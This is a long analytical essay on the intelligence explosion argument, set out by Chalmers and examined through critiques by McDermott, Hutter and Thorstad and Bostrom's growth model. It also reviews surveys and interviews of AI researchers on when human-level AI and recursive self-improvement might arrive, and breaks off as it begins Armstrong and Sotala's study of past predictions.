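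Selmer Bringsjord based his objection on the theory of computation. An ordinary computer can never create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve, so he concluded that AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that a superintelligence would not need to solve such problems. If human minds are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and that class could also include something more intelligent than Einstein.

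### Going beyond the human level

Chalmers's extension premise relies on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies.

Brain emulation has the same problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Emulation is therefore poor support for the extension premise, even though it is the technology that best supports the equivalence premise. Chalmers expected emulations to help indirectly, since researchers could run them faster, modify them or use them to learn how thinking works. He thought machine learning and artificial evolution were more clearly extendible, because people could improve the algorithm or run it for longer.

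McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that no method can be extended without limit. According to Awret's summary, he also argued that better hardware could not be taken for granted, because breakthroughs in hardware design are sudden and unpredictable. Chalmers replied that a method needed to be extended only slightly, enough to get from AI to AI+. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to invent new methods.

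The growth of language models since then supports Chalmers on this point, at least below the human level. OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 largely by making the same kind of model much larger. But people may not be able to extend the method that first reaches human level, since a system trained on human writing might be harder to improve once it has learned what people know.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's (2012) chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* is a companion to Chalmers's paper. It opens with Vernor Vinge's remark that computers will probably be as smart as humans, "but only briefly", which summarizes the extension premise. They define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, whereas Chalmers compares a machine with the most intelligent individual. A machine could far surpass any one scientist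 and still achieve less than the world's scientists do together, so someone could accept Chalmers's conclusion and reject theirs.

Muehlhauser and Salamon also answered a more technical part of McDermott's objection. He had defined an extendible method so strictly that each improved program would have to solve ever larger problems from a very hard class, exactly and in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that no such program exists. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed, but pointed out that an explosion requires only that programs come to greatly outperform people, who cannot solve these problems efficiently either.

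### Why proportionality matters

The amplification premise is the formal version of Good's argument. Chalmers calls the first machine that exceeds human intelligence AI₁ and its creator AI₀. The ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s is δ, which is greater than 1. If AI₁ and every later system can create a successor that is more intelligent by the same ratio, the series eventually passes any level of intelligence, including superintelligence.

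All of this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. To illustrate how it might fail, he described intelligence increasing by 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. The table compares that series with two others, all starting from an intelligence of 1.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
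|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent every time | 2.6 | 117 | about 13,800 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent (10 divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 per cent (half the previous gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With constant gains of 10 per cent, intelligence increases a hundredfold after 49 generations. When each gain is half the previous one, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. In the middle row, the gains shrink but intelligence still grows without limit, although it takes more than 600 generations to double. A critic of the amplification premise therefore does not have to show that intelligence has an upper limit, because gains that shrink fairly slowly would also prevent an explosion.

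Proportionality also does not determine how long a generation takes. If each takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years, which is too long to count as "soon after". Chalmers therefore added that AI+ systems would probably run on hardware much faster than the brain. In his most extreme example, each machine spends two years of its own time designing a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. To an outside observer, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. He did not expect this to happen, since the laws of physics limit both speed and intelligence. But most of the suddenness comes from faster hardware, and without it the same gains in intelligence would take a century.

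### Limits, take-off and diminishing returns

Chalmers considered three structural obstacles, or reasons intelligence might not amplify itself at all. People might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, but he thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there. People might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, though their ability to write and improve programs suggests otherwise. Finally, returns might diminish, which he considered perhaps the most serious obstacle.

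Chalmers gave two main reasons to expect that gains in intelligence would not diminish. First, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. Second, small differences in ability among people already seem to have large effects. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". Chalmers added that even if gains in intelligence diminished, a small gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

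Chalmers also discussed the worry that gradual improvement might get stuck at a design that no small change can improve. He thought this unlikely because intelligence can vary in many ways, and because designers can switch to a very different design if they see it is promising.

McDermott pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had excluded this by definition, because each system in his series must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. The reply is logically correct, but if returns diminish, at some point no machine can create a successor that meets the definition, and the series ends. Chalmers acknowledged that a critic could still challenge the premise in this way.

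He also argued that the limit might not matter much. Suppose that a machine is no more intelligent than a genius but can do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought such a machine would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone trained to teach better than any existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, and Chalmers thought the reasons were instructive. Ordinary training may never produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better. The capacity of the human brain also limits what any teacher can achieve. The parody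 does not refute Good, because AI designers can change the machine they are improving, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have. But it has the same form as his argument, so it shows that the form alone cannot establish the conclusion.

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument's success might depend largely on it. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander did raise the issue, arguing that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. In his reply, Chalmers answered only Aleksander's other points.

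### What it would mean for intelligence to explode

Chalmers assumed for most of his 2010 paper that a single measure could rank all systems by intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* challenges this assumption, pointing out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if there is a scale to measure it on. Machines already do some things far better than people and others far worse, so they may have no single position on such a scale.

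Chalmers had anticipated the difficulty and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that improves along with it, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can create still better programmers, programming ability will explode, and scientific reasoning with it.

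The restated argument is easier to test, because researchers can measure programming ability more directly than intelligence. But it could also fail in a new way, because programming might improve enormously while other abilities hardly change. The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar doubt at an event described in the blog post *The Singularity, Again*, suggesting that human intelligence may be a "bag of tricks" that will not explode. Chalmers expected enough abilities to be connected for an explosion to be interesting, but he left open how closely.

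Hutter, an AI researcher who agreed with most of Chalmers's conclusions, asked what anyone would observe during an explosion. He imagined a virtual world inhabited by intelligent programs. If engineers speed up the programs and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants will notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside will see the programs speed up until their activity is too fast to follow. Efficiently compressed information looks like random noise, so the activity of a very advanced society might eventually look like noise too. So an explosion could happen without either group recognising it.

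In 2012 Chalmers replied that some processes would probably not speed up, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with those processes. People outside would also notice the effects, even if only briefly. His reply is convincing for any explosion that matters to people, since machines that build factories or cure diseases have effects that people can see without decoding anything.

Hutter's second question was whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake cannot improve, however fast they think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no practical computer could calculate it. Hutter and a colleague had proposed a general measure of intelligence that averages a system's expected success over all possible environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. Scores fall between 0 and 1, and a theoretical program called AIXI gets the highest.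 No real computer can run AIXI, but machines could come closer and closer to it.

Hutter showed that whether intelligence explodes can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily from 0 towards a perfect score of 1, there is no explosion. But if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100 and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. The score grows without limit as the program approaches perfection, even though the program plays the same chess. Hutter found the original scale more natural for chess, but added that among machines close to the limit, a tiny advantage might decide which of them wins a competition.

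Chalmers had also noticed that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricted it to scales that match people's intuitive idea of intelligence. Intuition is a poor guide here, because nobody has experience of machines far above the human level. Proportionality has a clear meaning only for things people can count, such as the months a research project takes.

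Hutter also thought an explosion was implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even if the programs improved their own algorithms. In 2026, Chan and colleagues took this scenario more seriously than any other.

### Whether someone would stop it

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People might decide not to build more intelligent machines, or the machines might decide not to build successors. Hutter agreed that disinclination was the most likely reason an explosion would not happen, though he did not think such disinclination very likely.

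When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power would then probably build it first. Their reasoning explains why one country might not stop alone, but it would not apply if the leading countries agreed to stop together.

In the symposium, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", a machine slightly more intelligent than humans, to prevent anyone from building a more powerful one until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that such a machine would be harder to build than an ordinary one of equal intelligence, so someone would probably have built a more intelligent ordinary machine by the time it was ready. He thought a worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this problem, but doubted that countries could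 coordinate one.

### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad took up the issue that most of the commentators had neglected. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He then gave five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would keep growing fast enough to leave people far behind:

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
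- Good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish go first. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problem and not the researcher, so replacing people with machines will not remove it.
- A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation can run faster but the rest cannot, the whole computation can become at most ten times as fast.
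- Physical limits on energy, materials and the size of transistors slow progress in hardware.
- Performance grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains.

Thorstad thought Chalmers had offered very little evidence to counter these reasons. The Turing example comes from one moment early in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that proportionality would last through many generations. In using it, Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Both criticisms are sound, and Chalmers's paper contains no other historical evidence for the thesis.

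Thorstad also criticised a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence I and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes the growth rate proportional to I² and produces a finite-time singularity. He based this on Moore's law, reasoning that if constant effort keeps doubling a system's capacity, each further unit of capacity must take less effort.

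Thorstad replied that the effort had not been constant, since sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But this correction makes less difference than he suggests. If capacity doubled every two years, it rose about three-millionfold over that period, so the effort per unit of added capacity still fell enormously. These figures lower the exponent in Bostrom's model from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a singularity.

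Thorstad's other reply is much stronger. Bostrom's calculation assumes that doubling the number of transistors on a chip doubles its intelligence. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

### Replies to Thorstad

Critics have replied in online discussions that Thorstad treats a very fast explosion and a slower one as the same hypothesis. Thorstad says that even exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, noting that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. But that would easily satisfy Chalmers's amplification premise, which allows decades. A bottleneck that limited machines to ten times the human pace would prevent the hyperbolic growth Thorstad has in mind, but the machines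 would still make ten years of progress in one year, which fits Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

Another reply is that the claim may not be so extraordinary. Someone who finds Roodman's accelerating curve of economic history convincing will think that further acceleration needs less evidence, though the strength of this reply depends on how accurate the curve is.

Critics also point out that diminishing returns do not rule out accelerating growth. Solomonoff's model, for example, can still produce a singularity when each doubling of computing power takes somewhat more research than the last. Thorstad can answer that diminishing returns are only one of his five reasons, and that a modeller can always cancel them out by assuming faster growth elsewhere. The two sides disagree about how large the effect is, which neither can determine by argument alone.

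One weakness of Thorstad's evidence on performance is that it depends on the scale used. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. This is Hutter's problem again, and it affects both sides. Defenders of an explosion who choose the steeper curve still have to show that the quantity it measures makes a machine better at designing machines.

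### Locating a disagreement

Chalmers hoped that anyone who rejected the explosion would have to say which premise was wrong. In 2012 Chalmers judged that he had partly succeeded. He counted about four contributions as wholeheartedly in favour of the idea, eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics had discussed his arguments in detail. (The contributors were not a sample of experts, so the count says little about how common each view was.)

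The method has worked better with Thorstad. He accepts human-level AI for the sake of argument but rejects sustained growth, so answering him would require evidence about how much a better AI system speeds up the design of the next one, not evidence that machines are approaching human ability.

Chalmers gave a probability for human-level AI by 2100 but none for the extension or amplification premise, so his argument does not establish how likely an explosion is. A reader who gives each of the three premises a 95 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the conclusion at 86 per cent. At 60 per cent each, the conclusion falls to 22 per cent, even though every premise is still more likely than not. Neither figure includes the chance of a defeater.

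Thorstad's wording does not settle whether he thinks the growth assumptions are false or only unsupported. In the abstract of his 2022 working paper, he called them "implausible". In the published version he called them "undersupported", which is more cautious because an assumption can lack support and still be true. Yet in the same version he wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

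Chalmers argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now.

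## Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, unlike a panel, each expert answers alone. Respondents usually give a date or a probability, so readers can see how much they disagree. The AAAI panel's short report did not show how much its members disagreed. Critics can also check whom the survey's organisers invited and how many replied. But respondents do not hear one another's objections and seldom explain their answers.

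Most surveys of AI researchers have asked when human-level AI will arrive, but fewer have asked what would happen afterwards, which is the question relevant to an intelligence explosion.

### Polls before 2012

By January 2015, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. The oldest was Michie's poll of 67 AI and computer science experts in 1972. Similar numbers of them expected machines to reach human level in 20 years, in 50 years, and in more than 50 years.

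In 2005 Bainbridge asked 26 technology experts when AI would be able to functionally replicate a human brain, and their median answer was 2085. A year later the organisers of AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked participants seven questions in an apparently informal poll. Of those who replied, 41 per cent thought AI would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

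Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-like abilities, and published the results in 2011. They asked for dates with and without extra funding, and about social impacts and promising approaches. In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute surveyed participants at Winter Intelligence, its own conference in Oxford on the impacts of AGI. The participants' median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2050.

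The 2011 survey's date is 35 years earlier than Bainbridge's, but the two surveys asked different kinds of people about different milestones. A machine could match people at most work without replicating a brain. The earlier date therefore does not show that experts had become more optimistic.

Muehlhauser reviewed these surveys for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016 and found that nearly all of them had at least one of three faults: most respondents were not AI scientists, the respondents were mainly researchers and enthusiasts of human-level AI, or the organisers had not used an objective criterion to choose them. He gave selection by attendance at AI@50 as an example of the last fault. Surveys taken at AGI conferences have the second fault, because someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to attend.

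### Müller and Bostrom's most-cited scientists

The one exception Muehlhauser found was part of a larger survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported the answers of four groups of experts whom they had questioned in 2012 and 2013. (A short version appeared in 2014.) For one group, they approached the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked by what year it would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. Muehlhauser gives the answers of the most-cited group:

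| Chance that it exists | Median year | Average year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50 per cent | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90 per cent | 2070 | 2168 |

The averages are later than the medians because some scientists named very distant years. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers varied, was 342 years for the 90 per cent date. Reporting only "2050" would hide most of this disagreement.

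Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a nuclear war could therefore answer 2050 without believing that machines would reach that level by then. The Uncertain Future dealt with this by asking about disasters separately.

Muehlhauser doubted that the dates were based on much knowledge. He suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years away. A date within ten years seems too early when nobody can see how to build the technology, and a date beyond 50 years sounds overconfident. The scientists' median of 2050 fell within this range, about 37 years away when they gave it. He also thought that Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations of computing power might have influenced many experts. If so, the surveys are not independent of the hardware trends they agree with.

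### What would follow human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom also asked how fast AI would develop after reaching the human level. According to their summary, experts expected the step to superintelligence to take less than 30 years. That would be fast enough for Chalmers, who allowed decades for each of the two steps between human-level AI and superintelligence. But it does not show that experts expected an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, with years of progress happening within months, because "less than 30 years" could mean two years or 29.

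In 2016 AI Impacts began a series of surveys that put the question more directly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the first of them, includes answers on how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives this distribution:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
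|---|---|
| 81–100 per cent ("quite likely") | 12 per cent |
| 61–80 per cent ("likely") | 17 per cent |
| 41–60 per cent ("about even") | 21 per cent |
| 21–40 per cent ("unlikely") | 24 per cent |
| 0–20 per cent ("quite unlikely") | 26 per cent |

Half the respondents gave the argument a chance of 40 per cent or less, and 29 per cent gave it more than 60. The average was between about 34 and 53 per cent, depending on where respondents' estimates fell within the ranges they chose. A committee could fairly have summarised these answers as "overall skepticism", the phrase AAAI's panel used, but its readers would not have guessed that almost three in ten respondents thought the argument was probably correct.

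A researcher can call the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct without forecasting one. They may accept that machines would speed up AI research but expect a war or a ban to intervene, a possibility Chalmers allowed for in his discussion of "defeaters". Others may reject the argument and still expect rapid progress for other reasons.

Respondents to the same survey also estimated the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically after human-level AI. The median estimate was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within 30 years. When respondents compared the two halves of their own careers, 65 per cent said that progress had been faster in the second half, though that progress came from human researchers.

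The definition of human-level AI affects all such answers. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI research is one of those tasks, so machines might take it over, and an explosion might begin, years before they can do every other task. A question about what happens after that point might then not cover the explosion. Müller and Bostrom's definition could instead be met too early, because machines could match typical workers in most professions and still be poor at AI research. The wait for superintelligence would then include the time they needed to get better at it.

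Muehlhauser made the related point that by the time a machine reaches the human level in its last remaining occupation, it will probably be vastly better than people in many others. A stricter definition of human-level AI therefore leaves a smaller gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

### Who replies

To address the faults of the early polls, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in certain leading conferences and journals. It used two conferences at first and six venues from 2023. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page on its 2024 survey.

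If the people who reply to a survey differ from those who do not, a larger sample will not reduce the resulting error unless the response rate also rises. The 2023 response rate was 15 per cent. At a rate of 10 per cent, if half of those who replied thought an intelligence explosion likely and only 30 per cent of the others did, the survey result would be 50 per cent but the true share would be 32 per cent.

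AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends the response rate as normal for this kind of survey. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which Hamilton found a median response rate of 26 per cent but expected about 10 per cent when organisers invite more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4 per cent. These comparisons show that AI Impacts' response rate was no worse than others', but they don't show that its sample was representative.

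The evidence on the second point is better. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because questions about human extinction annoyed them. AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents, so worried researchers' eagerness to take part cannot explain that figure.

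*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. Women, however, responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84 per cent of the average rate and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier.

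The check on worried researchers concerned the risk of extinction, so it applies only partly to an intelligence explosion. It also points to a difficulty that no sampling method removes. People who have studied the explosion closely often did so because they already found it plausible, while most published researchers know a great deal about machine learning but may never have considered how machines would change the pace of research. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest.

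Some critics would prefer fewer, better-paid respondents. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each, and a commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* calculated that the 2023 payments totalled about $138,000. The commenter suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering them perhaps $100 each. The same money would then pay for about 1,380 replies, a response rate of just under 35 per cent. The averages from such a sample would be slightly less precise but much less vulnerable to bias.

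### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asks about dates in two ways. Half the respondents receive a probability and give a year, for example the year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50 per cent chance of existing. The others receive a number of years and give a probability. Both groups should give the same curve of probability over time, but AI Impacts found in its early rounds that such changes of framing shifted the answers. It has used both forms ever since and combines them into one forecast.

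The choice between tasks and occupations matters far more. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and some when every occupation would be fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. The respondents put it decades later in every round:

| Survey | 50 per cent chance for all tasks | 50 per cent chance for all occupations |
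|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2116 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The 2016 date for occupations is the median answer of 100 years, whereas the other dates come from pooled forecasts.)

Because AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, the gap cannot come from asking different kinds of people. It resembles the inconsistency that Tversky and Kahneman found among forecasters in Istanbul. One possible reason is that "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as nurse or judge, that they find hard to imagine without a human. The surveyors do not know why the gap is so large.

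The headline forecasts leave out the question about occupations. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave a combined forecast of 2059 and acknowledged that excluding this question biased it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports dates for both tasks and occupations, but the date that moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023 was the one for tasks. From 2016 to 2024 the date for tasks moved by 19 years, about a third of the gap between the two wordings in 2024.

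The direction of change is more trustworthy than any one date, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar shift. Its 296 respondents, surveyed in 2019, had presented at two large machine-learning conferences, and they expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. The organisers also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, so they could study how individuals changed their minds as well as how the two samples differed.

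AI Impacts collected the answers to the 2024 survey in December 2024, but the survey did not appear until September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the six venues in 2023 and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. These researchers answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026, so 2042 is a poor guide to what they would say now.

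Wording also affects how worried researchers appear. The median respondent in 2024 gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Both results can be accurate, since someone may think a disaster fairly possible and still worry more about fraud or unemployment.

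### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, now questions a standing group of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also questions experienced forecasters and the general public. Repeated surveys can build up a record, which a single survey cannot. The institute asks for specific predictions and later measures how accurate they were, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

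In late spring 2026 the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr. The answers are weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because people could cause such a catastrophe with much less advanced AI than an explosion would produce, for instance by using it to design a virus. The panel's experts also expected generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent, Portfolio reports.

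One question asked panellists to predict what other panellists would say. This gives the institute a clear way to settle a forecast about something as vague as the overall pace of AI progress, but the results can mislead readers. The average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress. The institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of the scenario, but a panellist who is sure that the scenario will not happen might still expect a quarter of colleagues to say that it has. The institute corrected its report after criticism, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

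Even the corrected figure measures only panellists' views on how advanced AI will be in 2030, not whether they believe in an intelligence explosion. Two panellists could agree on how advanced it will be but disagree about whether machines or people will have done the research.

### Asking about self-improvement directly

In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI about recursive self-improvement. It defined this as a process in which a system helps to create a better version of itself, and which can then continue with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 per cent thought AI could already improve itself recursively, 21.4 per cent expected this within two years, 35 per cent expected it in three to 25 years and 2.9 per cent answered "never".

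This was a small poll, and the answers depend on how much help from AI counts. If an AI assistant writes most of the code for the next model, one researcher might say that the process exists, while another might say that it does not because people still choose the experiments. A yes also does not imply an intelligence explosion. In the same poll, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6 per cent thought that superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough.

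Interviews can separate these positions because the interviewer can ask what a person means. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies (defined in the study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofit organisations.

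The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, each time faster than before, until the process no longer needs people. This is narrower than Chan and colleagues' definition, under which people may still take part. Most participants expected AI to get there gradually, first becoming very good at programming, then handling parts of a research project, and finally carrying out whole projects. All but two were willing to discuss an explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed widely about when and how fast it would happen.

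In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits. Eleven mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought the ideas would be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change the field, so a machine has little to learn from. Two participants instead said that machines can easily produce ideas but cannot reliably reject the bad ones.

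One company researcher thought this ability to judge was the threshold for an explosion, arguing that human time would stop limiting progress once a model could evaluate and rank its own answers. The student's objection concerns the same ability, which researchers can test.

Despite their doubts, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said it would amplify the other risks, because faster progress would bring them sooner. A person can hold this view without expecting an intelligence explosion, since even a moderate acceleration could be too fast for regulators to keep up.

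The counts need some caution. Seven participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and ten from personal contacts and recommendations, so the group had thought about the idea far more than most researchers. Before asking whether an explosion was likely, the interviewers asked about the scenario *AI 2027* and described it to anyone who had not read it. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to sort some of the answers into categories, and they did not measure whether two human readers would interpret the interviews the same way. They write in one place that two participants clearly rejected recursive self-improvement, and in another that all but one accepted the possibility.

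### Laboratories and universities

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. University researchers more often thought it would take new ideas, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual change and objected to the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start working one day.

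Each group gave reasons for thinking the other was wrong. Company researchers said they had watched systems improve for years and had seen one objection after another fail. They regularly discussed self-improvement at work, and their leaders encouraged it. One doctoral student said that people who raised the subject in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have reasons to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Company researchers acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities to join companies. A professor from China reported widespread disbelief in China too, saying that Chinese companies cared more about applications and profit.

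The study covered only seven current company researchers and nine university researchers, so it can illustrate the divide but not measure it. Five of the nine university researchers were doctoral students, so seniority may explain some of the difference. Other evidence suggests that the gap extends beyond these interviews. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, though company heads are not neutral.

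The divide also affects how to read the larger surveys. AI Impacts recruits people who have published at certain venues. The leading companies have been publishing less there, so it thinks their researchers are probably under-represented. If these researchers are better informed because they work with unpublished systems, the surveys probably underestimate the chance of an explosion. But adding more of them would make the surveys less accurate if the companies mostly attract and reward people who already believe in one.

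## Armstrong and Sotala's test of past predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined published predictions going back to 1950 to see whether experts' beliefs about AI tend to be right, which surveys of those beliefs cannot show. They concluded that experts had shown no particular skill at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. One of their main findings came from a misread spreadsheet column, but their explanation of why such predictions are so hard does not depend on that finding.

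### Turning predictions into dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala analysed only those. They left aside predictions of what would happen if some condition were met. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion is a prediction of that sort, so the study did not test it.

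Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. He kept the dates unchanged for people who had predicted only a partial AI or only a superintelligent one, because the list contained about equal numbers of each.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" were harder to interpret, since they could mean either a range or an end date. In a later reanalysis, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts pointed out that Armstrong's rule could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although people probably mean much the same by both. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which a person implied that AI would more likely than not exist (median 2037), and the latest year by which they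 implied that it probably would not (median 2033). Armstrong's rule gave a median of 2030, a small difference given that the predictions range over about a century.

### What the 95 predictions seemed to show

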